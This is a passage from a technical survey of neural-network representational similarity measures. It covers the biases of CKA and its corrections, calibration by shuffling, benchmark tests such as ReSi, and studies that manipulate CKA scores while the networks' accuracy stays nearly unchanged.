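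The bias also affects comparisons between brain areas. The primary visual cortex, V1, had 997 voxels on average, while the left fusiform face area had 112. With 720 images, random data with as many voxels as V1 would score about twice as high against any given layer as random data with as many voxels as the face area. Only debiased CKA recovered a pattern known from earlier studies, in which early visual areas match early network layers best and later areas match later layers. When Murphy and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the images, the debiased score for V1 fell gradually. The score for a scene-responsive area, which had shown no alignment before the shuffling, did not change.

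Murphy and colleagues found that shuffled brain recordings scored differently from random numbers, and they suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general pattern shared by all brain data. A simpler explanation, based on the formula for the average shuffled score, is that recordings have fewer effective dimensions than random matrices of the same size. Correlations between voxels lower a recording's participation ratio, and shuffling does not change that ratio. When Murphy and colleagues drew random data using each voxel's own mean and standard deviation, the scores were the same as for standard random numbers. This fits the simpler explanation, because those data matched the individual voxels but not the correlations between them.

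### When only some features are visible

Debiased CKA corrects for a limited number of inputs but not for a limited number of features. For example, an electrode array in the visual cortex records a few hundred neurons out of many millions, but the researcher wants to know how similar the whole populations are. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA underestimates this similarity on average.

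Suppose a researcher samples p features at random from a large population in which all features have variance v, using so many inputs that input sampling no longer matters. With the kernel matrix divided by p, the HSIC of the sample with itself is the average squared covariance over all p² ordered pairs of features. In p(p − 1) of these pairs the two features are different, and their expected squared covariance is h, the population's HSIC with itself. The other p pairs match a feature with itself, and each contributes v². The average is

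h + (v² − h)/p = h(1 + (γ − 1)/p)

where γ = v²/h is the population's participation ratio. This is the diagonal problem again, with features in place of inputs. It affects only the denominator of CKA, because two separate samples have no features in common and the numerator contains no such self-pairs. For populations with participation ratios γ1 and γ2, the result is

debiased CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ1 − 1)/p1)(1 + (γ2 − 1)/p2))

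If two identical populations have 300 effective dimensions and the researcher samples 200 features from each, both factors under the root are 2.495, so the score is 0.40 instead of 1. With 10 effective dimensions, the score is 0.96. High-dimensional representations therefore look less similar than low-dimensional ones, even when the true similarity is the same.

Kang and colleagues trace the same error to the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. When a sample contains few neurons, its smaller principal components mix with one another and no longer align with the population's, which lowers their overlap with the other model's components. To correct for this, they assume that the population's eigenvalues follow a power law, estimate its rate of decay from the sample, and then search for the population overlaps that best explain the observed ones. They can recover only the leading components,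 because sampling distorts the rest too much.

Chun and colleagues instead leave out pairs of a feature with itself and divide by p(p − 1) rather than p². They tested this on recordings from two monkeys that had viewed thousands of natural images. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same brain area of the same animal should have a similarity of about 1. Ordinary and debiased CKA were well below that and rose with the number of electrodes, while the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected scores were about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for the intermediate area V4 and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing.

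The correction changes how well the vision networks appear to match the brain. In all three brain areas, the networks were about as similar to the monkeys as the two monkeys were to each other. The networks' best scores were lower with IT than with V1, but the similarity between the monkeys fell by a similar factor, so the lower scores alone don't show that the networks are poor models of late visual processing. For V4 and IT, ordinary and debiased scores had not levelled off even with every available electrode.

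Chun and colleagues also dispute the conclusion that debiasing makes CKA insensitive to the number of features. Random matrices have a true similarity of zero, so multiplying it by the factor above gives a debiased CKA of zero at any width. When the true similarity is positive, the number of features still affects the score.

Whether a CKA score is too high or too low can depend on whether the researcher regards the inputs or the features as an incomplete sample. Two random matrices with equal numbers of inputs and features have an ordinary CKA of about 0.50. *Centered Kernel Distance* points out that this score falls toward 0 as the number of inputs grows and the number of features stays fixed. If the number of features grows instead, both kernel matrices approach a multiple of the identity and the score rises toward 1.

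Researchers disagree about a similar case, in which two random networks receive the same inputs. Chun and colleagues count two populations of random linear features as perfectly aligned, because with enough features both would give the same kernel. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses independent random networks with shared inputs as an example of representations with no systematic similarity. When all of a trained network's features are visible, there is usually no larger population to estimate, so debiased CKA is the more natural choice. With brain recordings, it is hard to avoid correcting for missing features.

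### Calibrating scores by shuffling

Debiasing requires a separate derivation for each measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proposes a calibration procedure that works with any similarity score:

1. Calculate the score for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and calculate the score again, repeating this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and find the threshold τ below which about 95 percent of them lie.
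4. If the original score s is above τ, report (s − τ) / (1 − τ). Otherwise report 0.

The 200 shuffles and the original pairing give 201 scores, and τ is the 191st from the bottom. If the two models are unrelated, the original pairing is another random pairing, so its score has at most a 5 percent chance of being among the top ten. This holds whatever the distribution of the data, provided the inputs are interchangeable. Some inputs, such as frames from the same video, are not interchangeable, so a researcher would have to keep such groups together when shuffling.

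The division by 1 − τ is there because chance also inflates the scores of models that are genuinely similar. Suppose two models have the same number of features, and each feature has a correlation of 0.5 with one counterpart in the other model and none with the rest. The true CKA is 0.25. If c is the chance score for unrelated data of the same size, the expected ordinary score is about

c + (1 − c) × 0.25

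With 1,024 inputs, the raw score is 0.62 for 1,024 features and 0.85 for 4,096. Subtracting the chance score c and dividing by 1 − c recovers 0.25 in both cases. The calibrated score is slightly below 0.25 because it uses τ, which is slightly higher than c.

In simulations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 features, calibrated scores stayed at zero for unrelated data, including data with many extreme values. The false positive rate was at most 5 percent, and detection improved quickly as the researchers strengthened the shared signal. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. The threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores after 100 to 200. Each shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of an existing kernel matrix, so 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card.

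The threshold also grew with width in trained vision networks. For pairs of networks from the same family, all given the same 1,024 images, the threshold had a correlation of 0.88 with the combined number of features.

The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score does not depend on model width. This score is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two models share. For unrelated models compared on n inputs, the expected score is k / (n − 1), because that is the chance that a neighbour in one model is also a neighbour in the other. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, it is about 0.01. Comparing how raw CKA and raw neighbour scores change with model size can therefore be misleading, because wider models raise only CKA's chance level.

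Shuffling is a useful check on debiased scores too. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, used debiased CKA to compare a language model's embeddings of 1,024 captions with a vision model's embeddings of the matching images. Averaging the language model's activations over the tokens it generated raised the score. But when they shuffled the captions and images, averaging affected the score even for unrelated pairs, which made it a confounder.

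### The best of many layer pairs

Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from, so the highest score produced by chance tends to rise with depth. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs. If the pairs were independent, about seven would exceed a 5 percent significance threshold by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but the highest score is still inflated.

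*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* gives an upper bound on how much taking the maximum over M layer pairs inflates the score. The bound grows with √(log M) and does not require the pairs to be independent. To correct for the inflation, the researcher calibrates the maximum itself by applying the same shuffle to every layer of one model, recalculating all the scores and recording the highest. Repeating this with new shuffles gives a distribution of chance maxima. Using one shuffle for all layers preserves the correlations between them.

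The paper tested this on pairs of synthetic models with 2 to 128 unrelated random layers each and eight times as many features as inputs. The highest raw CKA score rose with the number of layers, even when the researchers calibrated the score for each pair of layers before taking the maximum. The result stayed stable only when they calibrated the maximum itself. A later section covers what happens to reported similarities between vision and language models after this correction.

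A shuffled baseline corrects for chance agreement but not for features the researcher never recorded. *Centered Kernel Distance* raises this objection and looks for a measure that researchers can estimate without bias when they sample both inputs and features.

### A distance with an unbiased estimator

CKA cannot be that measure, because it has no unbiased estimator. To prove this, *Centered Kernel Distance* constructs two populations of features from two uncorrelated functions of the input, a and b, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Every feature in the first population is a. In the second, a randomly drawn feature is a with probability t and b with probability 1 − t. The HSIC between the populations is t, and their HSICs with themselves are 1 and t² + (1 − t)², so

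CKA = t / √(t² + (1 − t)²)

A researcher who samples p2 features from the second population can learn about t only from how many of them are a. That number has a binomial distribution, so the expected value of any estimator is a polynomial in t. Because of its square root, CKA is not a polynomial in t, so no estimator of it can be unbiased over a whole range of t.

The squared centered kernel distance avoids the problem because it contains no ratio. It is HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2HSIC(K, L), which in this case equals 2(1 − t)², a polynomial. In general, researchers can estimate it without bias with Song's estimator for the cross term and Chun and colleagues' correction for the other two terms. As with debiased CKA, an individual estimate can be negative.

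The paper also limits how much this estimate varies between samples. Let D² be the true squared distance, and let ε = 1/n + 1/p1 + 1/p2, where p1 and p2 are the numbers of features sampled. The variance is at most

C(D²ε + ε²)

where the constant C depends on how extreme individual activations can be. The rate does not depend on the dimension of the input space, so comparing two networks on natural photographs need not require more images than comparing them on simple patterns. By contrast, estimating how a single neuron responds across all possible images can require a number of samples that grows exponentially with that dimension. The bound also tightens for similar models, since the first term vanishes when D is zero.

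With 10,000 images and 100 neurons from each brain, ε is 0.0201. Doubling the number of images reduces it only to 0.02005, while doubling the number of neurons reduces it to 0.0101. The paper therefore recommends using roughly equal numbers of inputs and features, unless one costs much more to collect. Simulated networks, image networks and recordings from monkeys all followed the predicted pattern. In the same tests, the variance of CKA estimates changed irregularly from one setting to another. When the researchers used small samples to rank pairs of networks and brain areas by similarity, the distance came closer to the full-data ranking than CKA did.

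The drawback is that the distance depends on scale. If a copy of a network has every embedding doubled in length, the distance between the two is three times the norm of the original's centered kernel matrix. Researchers who regard overall scale as arbitrary would have to normalise first. Dividing each centered matrix by its own norm makes the squared distance equal to 2 − 2CKA, which again has no unbiased estimator.

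## Tests in which the right answer is known

To test whether a measure ranks trained networks in a sensible order, researchers assemble a set of representations, decide beforehand which pairs should count as similar, and then check whether the scores agree. This test is needed because the mathematics of a measure shows only which differences it ignores, and shuffling shows only what score to expect by chance.

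### Matching layers across training runs

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from different random starting weights. They assumed that each layer should be more similar to the layer at the same depth in another copy than to any other layer of that copy. For each layer of each network, they found the highest-scoring layer in each of the other nine networks and counted how often it was the one at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so every search had nine candidates and guessing would succeed 11.1 percent of the time.

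| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC, without normalisation | 22.2% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |

Linear CKA was wrong in about six of the 810 searches. HSIC, which is CKA without the final division, was wrong in more than three quarters of them. For a given layer of the first network, HSIC ranks each candidate by its CKA score multiplied by the size of its kernel matrix, so a layer with large activations can outscore the correct one.

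Plain CCA did no better than guessing, and its mean correlation did far worse, so it consistently preferred the wrong layers. Layer width is a likely cause. For unrelated data, the mean squared correlation between two layers is about p/n, where p is the number of features in the wider layer and n is the number of examples, so wide layers tend to score higher by chance. Flattening the first layer's 16 feature maps of 32 by 32 positions gives 16,384 features, and even with the 50,000 training images the chance level is 0.33. Kornblith and colleagues tried several cutoffs for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

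The same test gave a different result on ten Transformer encoders, each with 12 sublayers. It used activations from four points within each sublayer, for 75,804 tokens of text. Every measure did much better than guessing, which would succeed 8.3 percent of the time. Accuracy ranged from 36.9 percent for regression to 98.1 percent for RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.4 times the median distance.

| Point in the sublayer | CCA, mean squared correlation | Linear CKA |
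|---|---|---|
| After layer normalisation | 87.8% | 78.6% |
| After the learned scaling of each feature | 87.8% | 95.6% |
| After attention or the feed-forward network | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| After adding the sublayer's input back in | 95.2% | 73.6% |

CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. All the sublayers have the same width, and the tokens far outnumber the features, so CCA avoided the problems it had with convolutional layers. CKA's large lead in the first test is therefore evidence that it works better when layers are wide and samples are limited, but it does not show that CKA is better at matching layers in general.

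A measure can also pass the test just by detecting any property that changes with depth and stays stable between training runs. It can ignore whatever differs between runs and still pass, even if some of those differences matter.

### Changes that affect what a classifier can use

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, used network behaviour to define the right answer. They argued that a good measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network can do, and specific, meaning that other changes do not affect it. Their main indicator of behaviour was probing accuracy, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the representation. They focused on linear CKA, projection-weighted CCA and Procrustes distance, and scaled all representations to the same overall size before comparing them.

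They began with two informal tests. To test specificity, they took five pairs of BERT models pretrained from different random seeds and compared every layer of one model with every layer of both. By projection-weighted CCA, a model's seventh layer was farther from the other model's seventh layer than from any other layer of its own model, so changing the seed had a larger effect than large changes in depth. By CKA, the seventh layer was closer to the other model's seventh layer than to layers 4 and 10 of its own model. Procrustes distance fell between the two measures and distinguished layers once they were four or five apart.

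To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and tested how well a linear classifier could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They called a deletion detectable by a similarity measure once it changed the representation more, according to that measure, than a change of random seed would. With the full representation, the classifier was 80 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

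Projection-weighted CCA detected the change after the layer had lost about 55 percent of its 768 components, when accuracy had fallen to 75 percent. Procrustes distance detected it after about 85 percent were gone and accuracy was 70 percent. CKA did not detect it until 97 percent were gone, leaving about 23 components, and accuracy had fallen to 63 percent.

CKA's weighting by variance, described earlier, accounts for this. After a deletion, the score against the original is

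CKA = √(sum of λ² over the components kept / sum of λ² over all components)

The Procrustes similarity has the same form as CKA, with λ in place of λ². Suppose a layer has ten components with variance 9 and a hundred with variance 0.1. Deleting the hundred small components removes a tenth of the total variance. CKA falls only to √(810/811), or 0.9994, while the Procrustes similarity falls to √0.9, or 0.949.

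Ding and colleagues then made these informal tests quantitative. They took the most accurate representation in each set as the reference. For each of the others, they recorded its distance from the reference, according to the measure being tested, and the difference in accuracy. They scored the measure by the Spearman rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences. The sets contained 30,480 examples in total.

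| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and pretraining seed | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT layer and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and pretraining seed | Probe, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
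| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Procrustes distance was always close to the best score in the first four rows, whereas CKA and projection-weighted CCA each did well in some rows and worse in others. On the language tests, Procrustes distance averaged 0.58, slightly ahead of CKA at 0.56 and projection-weighted CCA at 0.54. On image networks, CKA and Procrustes distance were about level, at 0.31 and 0.30. Ding and colleagues could not calculate projection-weighted CCA there because the layers had more features than there were images.

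The HANS row shows that some of the sensitivity to random seeds that looked like a defect in the first informal test was a response to real differences in behaviour. HANS is a set of sentence pairs designed to expose models that rely on overlapping words. A hundred BERT models, fine-tuned on the same data with different seeds, performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the HANS pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. All three measures detected some of this difference from the embeddings of ordinary sentences alone, and projection-weighted CCA detected the most.

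No measure did well on the last two rows. The measures also did poorly when Ding and colleagues compared a hundred image networks by their accuracy on corrupted photographs, with correlations of about 0.05. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little in these sets, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one. They offer these cases as a challenge for new measures.

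### Six tests and 24 measures

The ReSi benchmark, from Klabunde and colleagues, tests measures against a wider range of known answers. Its 2025 version runs six tests on 24 measures, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. The graph models classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network.

Two of the tests use what Klabunde and colleagues call grounding by prediction. They train ten models that differ only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs, and correlate each measure with differences in the models' outputs. The first test uses the difference in accuracy. The second compares outputs input by input, using the share of inputs on which two models choose different classes and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart their predicted probabilities are. This approach needs no theory of why the models differ, but their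 outputs may differ because of the final classifier instead of the representation.

The other four tests use grounding by design, in which the researchers train models so that they know which should be alike:

- **Label randomisation:** some groups learn from correct labels and others from labels that are partly or wholly random, which they can only memorise.
- **Shortcuts:** the training data contain a clue to the label, such as a coloured dot in the image or an extra token before the sentence. The clue is more reliable for some groups than for others.
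- **Augmentation:** groups train on data with different amounts of distortion, such as noise in images, altered words in sentences or missing edges in graphs.
- **Layer order:** within one network, layers that are close together should be more similar than layers that are far apart.

For the first three of these, a good measure should give pairs from the same group higher scores than pairs from different groups. The benchmark measures how well the scores separate the two kinds of pairs by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect separation. With three groups of five models, 30 of the 105 pairs come from the same group, so a random ranking would score about 0.29. Klabunde and colleagues also checked that the training had worked, and dropped groups whose accuracies overlapped. For this reason, they left the vision transformers out of the ImageNet100 augmentation test.

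On average across all the tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which compares each input's nearest neighbours, was the best measure for vision, and nearest-neighbour measures also did best on graphs. Procrustes distance was consistently in the top half.

Klabunde and colleagues report detailed results for one model and dataset in each domain. The table gives CKA's score in each test, followed by its rank among the 24 measures. Tied measures all receive the best rank in their tied group. The scores in the first two rows and the last row are Spearman correlations, and the others are areas under the precision-recall curve.

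| Test | Graphs (GraphSAGE, Flickr) | Language (BERT, film reviews) | Vision (ResNet18, ImageNet100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.27 (10th) | −0.06 (10th) | 0.36 (1st) |
| Output difference | 0.58 (4th) | 0.48 (7th) | 0.30 (3rd) |
| Label randomisation | 0.66 (6th) | 0.59 (7th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 (1st) | 0.38 (13th) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Augmentation | 0.75 (11th) | 0.61 (2nd) | 0.90 (5th) |
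| Layer order | 0.89 (14th) | 0.96 (8th) | 0.87 (5th) |

In these examples, CKA looks strongest on the vision model, although its best domain overall is language. Results from a single network are a poor guide to how well a measure does overall, especially on the accuracy test. Across seven vision architectures trained on CIFAR-100, CKA's correlation with accuracy differences ranged from −0.20 for ResNet18 to 0.90 for the largest vision transformer. Most other measures also scored highly on that transformer, probably because a few of its ten training runs differed greatly from the rest.

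Differences in output are a better target than differences in accuracy. On the same seven architectures, CKA's median correlation was 0.47 with the divergence between outputs and 0.23 with the difference in accuracy. Two models can both be right 80 percent of the time but make mistakes on different images. Their difference in accuracy is then zero, so a measure that correctly detects that the models differ scores worse on the accuracy test.

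The choice of embedding also affects the results. BERT's score of 0.38 on shortcuts is computed with the embedding of the special token that feeds the classifier. Using the mean over all tokens instead lowers it to 0.27, about what a random ranking would give.

When Islam and colleagues reran ReSi with RBF kernels, as described earlier, they found the same split between language and vision. They were testing their own measure, but the result suggests that the split does not depend on the linear kernel. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) uses ReSi and a second benchmark to test measures that compare whole networks instead of single layers, and also reports that performance depends heavily on the task.

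### Choosing the right answer

Klabunde and colleagues say that representational similarity has no general ground truth, because models can differ in many ways at once. The designers of every test therefore partly decide what counts as similar when they choose the right answer, and that choice favours some measures over others.

Projection-weighted CCA is the clearest example of a measure that does well on one test and badly on another. In ReSi, it ordered the layers of BERT perfectly, scoring 1.00. But in Ding and colleagues' experiments, it rated corresponding layers of two BERT models as less similar than distant layers of one model. Ding and colleagues suggest that layers of the same network easily preserve its many small components, while a new random seed changes them. A measure that gives these components a lot of weight will therefore do well at ordering layers within a network and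 badly at matching them between networks. CKA gives them almost no weight, which helps it match layers but keeps it from detecting when these components are deleted.

How a measure treats scale also affects its score. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether the representations are first scaled to the same overall size. On BERT's label randomisation test, the version with scaling scores 0.49 and the one without scores 0.86, so the overall size of the embeddings evidently carries information about how much a model has memorised. CKA discards this information by design, which puts it at a disadvantage on this test, but a researcher who considers overall size arbitrary would want it discarded.

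A measure can also pass some tests without comparing the geometry of the embeddings. One of ReSi's simplest measures is the difference in length between the two models' average embeddings. On the ResNet18 label randomisation test, it scores a perfect 1.00, the same as CKA. But it would also rate two unrelated representations as identical if their average embeddings had the same length. A good result in a test by design shows that a measure detects some effect of how the models were trained, but this effect need not be a similarity in the usual sense.

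With artificial data, a researcher can specify the structure exactly, but must still decide which parts of it a similarity score should reflect. In one experiment by Islam and colleagues, the points form two separate clusters, and the second representation moves the clusters farther apart. They treat the two representations as equivalent because the number and shape of the clusters stay the same, so they count the drop in CKA's score as a failure. The drop would be correct for someone interested in the distances between inputs.

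*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows a further difficulty with grounding by prediction. The paper compared representations while allowing three kinds of map between them: rotations, rotations with scaling, and general linear maps with a shift. In all three cases, very high similarity almost guaranteed that the models would perform about equally well, but models with low similarity often did too. A low score for two models that behave alike may be correct, because the models may have reached the same answers in different ways. Tests that correlate scores with behaviour count such cases as errors, which is one reason to expect correlations well below 1 even from a good measure. Klabunde and colleagues accept a similar limit for their designed groups, since models that behave identically can still differ internally.

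Other researchers have chosen different right answers. Klabunde and colleagues cite Boix-Adserà et al., who tested whether measures could distinguish architectures, and Tang et al., who tested whether measures could distinguish models by the data they had learned from. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also concerns how well measures distinguish families of models. The most relevant test for a study is the one whose right answer is closest to the study's question. For instance, someone looking for models that rely on a shortcut in text would learn more from CKA's poor results in the shortcut column for language than from its first place in language overall.

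All the tests above use only the order of the scores, so adding 0.3 to every score would not change the results. A measure can therefore rank first even if nobody knows whether 0.8 is a high score. The level depends partly on the inputs. Two nearly identical photographs will be close together in almost any network, even an untrained one, and this raises the score of every pair of models. Cui et al. (2022) proposed a correction intended to remove the similarity that representations inherit from the inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes their method as only a partial correction for chance agreement that does not account for choosing the highest-scoring of many layer pairs.

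## Changing the score without changing what the model does

Benchmarks such as ReSi test whether a measure's scores track differences that researchers created between networks. Researchers can also change a network's embeddings while keeping its behaviour fixed, and see how far the score moves. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, and made linear CKA very low or very high while accuracy barely changed.

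### Moving a group of inputs

Davari and colleagues start from a centered representation X and make a copy in which one group of embeddings stays in place and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. They proved that as c grows, the linear CKA score between X and the copy approaches

ρ / (1 − ρ) × ‖m‖² / V × √R

Here ρ is the share of inputs that stay in place, and m is their mean embedding. V is the total variance of X, which equals the average squared length of its embeddings, and R is the participation ratio of its covariance eigenvalues.

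When c is large, the move dominates everything else in the copy. After centering, the copy is close to c times a single feature g, which equals −(1 − ρ) for the inputs that stayed and ρ for those that moved. The score therefore approaches the CKA between X and g:

‖Xᵀg‖² / (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖g‖²)

Because X is centered, the embeddings that stayed add up to nρm and the others to −nρm, so Xᵀg = −nρm. The squared length of g is nρ(1 − ρ), and the definition of the participation ratio gives ‖XXᵀ‖ = nV / √R. Substituting these three values gives the limit, which does not include the direction of the move or the number of features.

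The first factor, ρ / (1 − ρ), is 1 when half of the inputs stay and 1/9 when a tenth stay. The second factor is large only if the group that stayed was already set apart from the other inputs. It is tiny for a group chosen at random, and the limit is then about √R / (n − 1), which is the average score between X and a single feature after shuffling. The third factor, √R, raises the limit for high-dimensional representations, although a group's mean usually accounts for less of the variance in them.

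In an idealised final layer with ten classes of equal size, each collapsed to one point and all ten points equally far apart, R is 9. If one class stays and nine move, the factors are 1/9, 1 and 3, so CKA falls to a limit of 0.33. If nine stay and one moves, the factors are 9, 1/81 and 3, which gives the same limit.

Davari and colleagues tested the effect on two clusters in 1,000 dimensions. They drew 10,000 points from a cube with sides of length 1 and another 10,000 from a second cube centered 1.1 away along the first axis, then moved the second cube in a random direction. No distance within either cube changed and the clusters stayed separate, but CKA quickly dropped below 0.2. The theorem predicts a limit of about 0.11, the product of the factors 1, 0.0036 and 31.4.

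RBF CKA also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. It did not change at 0.2 times the median, probably because the bandwidth was too small rather than because the score is robust. Points in a 1,000-dimensional cube are all about equally far apart, so at that bandwidth the kernel value for two different points is about 0.000004. As explained earlier, the score is then near 1 for any two sets of embeddings.

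### Why a linear classifier can be unaffected

A linear classifier computes w·x for an embedding x and each class's weight vector w, then picks the class with the highest result. Moving the embedding any distance c in a direction u at right angles to w doesn't change that result, because w·(x + cu) = w·x. With ten classes and 64 features, the weight vectors span at most ten dimensions, so embeddings can move in at least 54 independent directions without changing any output. A hidden layer followed by an equally wide one may have no such direction, in which case the later weights would also have to change to keep the outputs the same.

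Davari and colleagues tried this on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images. A linear classifier fitted to the embeddings was about 91 percent accurate. They then moved the embeddings of all the images in one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. The classifier remained more than 90 percent accurate, while CKA fell close to 0.

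The copy's geometry has changed, since most of its variance now lies along one axis. The low score misleads only readers who take it to mean that the two representations support different decisions.

### A single outlier

The limit is the same whichever of the two groups moves, so the formula also covers moving a single embedding. The first factor is then about 1/n. With 10,000 inputs, moving one embedding far away can bring CKA almost to zero even though the other 9,999 are identical in both representations.

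However, the outlier has to move very far. Suppose the participation ratio is 9 and the outlier moves in a direction in which the other embeddings do not vary. CKA is still 0.71 after the outlier has moved 58 times the typical length of an embedding, and it falls to 0.10 only after a move of about 180 times that length. Davari and colleagues also had to move the embedding of a single CIFAR-10 image relatively far. In large networks, a few images can become dominant without any intervention, and the next section describes their effect on layer maps.

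### Training a network to show a chosen layer map

Davari and colleagues also changed the weights of whole networks instead of editing embeddings. They took a trained CIFAR-10 network and continued training it with two objectives. One kept its outputs close to those of the original network, and the other penalised differences between its layer map (the grid of CKA scores for every pair of layers) and a target map. They reduced the weight on the map objective whenever validation accuracy had fallen too far below the original, and otherwise increased it.

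The table gives test accuracy in percent for three target maps.

| Network and kernel | Original | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.8 × median | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.4 × median | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

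In this study, a network with similar scores throughout its layer map was only 0.4 points less accurate, although earlier studies had found that the early and late layers of well-trained networks differ. The researchers also produced maps that resembled a Christmas tree and a goblin, with little loss of accuracy. They then gave the layer map of a normal ResNet-34 to versions two, four and five times as wide. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points and rose in one case.

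The altered networks were also about as accurate as the original on corrupted images, averaging between 65.5 and 66.0 percent, compared with 66.0 for the original. On microscope images of lymph nodes, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 images, the altered ResNets still produced maps that resembled the target.

Making all layers dissimilar reduced performance more in some settings. The vision transformer lost 3.5 points, and the convolutional network lost 4.2 with the narrower RBF bandwidth. Davari and colleagues describe the transformer's loss as minimal, but it suggests that a network cannot always be made to produce an arbitrary map without losing performance.

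The objective did not specify how the embeddings should change. In the network with similar scores throughout, a plot of the last hidden layer showed that training had pushed some images of one class far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

### High scores in early layers

High scores can be as hard to interpret as low ones. Davari and colleagues compared three networks: one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained on random labels, and one with random weights. In the early layers, the normal network had high CKA scores with both of the others, whether or not the networks started from the same random seed.

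The filters in the first two layers looked very different across the three networks. This is weak evidence against the scores, because different filters can preserve similar relations among images. Early layers are also only a few steps from the pixels, so much of the agreement may come from the images themselves, which is the problem Cui et al. tried to correct. The researchers found stronger evidence when they trained linear classifiers on the activations of these layers. Despite the high scores, the three networks' features were not equally useful for recognising the images.

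### Whether ordinary training makes such changes

Davari and colleagues say they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or recent work that uses it, and that some of the changes they studied may never arise in many applications. They urge caution especially when researchers do not know or control how a model was trained, as with many downloaded models. They also recommend using several measures and interpreting each result in terms of the kind of similarity its measure captures.

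Ordinary training does not include a target for the layer map. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also discourages the very large activations that the theorem requires. The retrained networks show that networks with very different layer maps can have nearly the same accuracy, but not how often such differences arise on their own. Estimating that requires comparing networks trained in the usual way on the same task.

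### Recurrent networks with similar dynamics

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, combining each new input with its current state, a vector of activations. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 such networks on each of three tasks. They varied the architecture, activation function, width, weight penalty and random seed. In one task, the network received three streams of occasional +1 and −1 pulses and was trained to output the value of the latest pulse in each stream.

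The researchers described how a network solved this task by looking for its fixed points, which are states that stay the same when no new pulse arrives. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of three remembered values, arranged like the corners of a cube. Unstable fixed points lay between them, and a small push from one of these sent the state towards one corner or another. The researchers started each network near each of its fixed points 100 times and recorded where the state went to build a graph of its transitions.

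These graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, but SVCCA scores grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function, and CKA gave similar groupings. In another task, where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals, SVCCA scores could be higher between a trained and an untrained network than between two trained networks with different activation functions.

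The graphs agreed partly because they leave out most of the geometry and because the researchers discarded the few networks with an unusual number of fixed points. In the adding task, even a comparison based on fixed points separated the networks by activation function. Still, the networks' geometry depended heavily on the activation function, even though they all came from ordinary training and performed well.

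### Features that dominate the variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found that a network can represent two features very unequally even when it computes both perfectly. They trained small networks with 32 binary inputs to produce two outputs. The easy output copied one input, and the hard output indicated whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both outputs with perfect accuracy on new data.

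In the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained far more of the variance than the hard one. On a plot of the first two principal components, the embeddings formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest.

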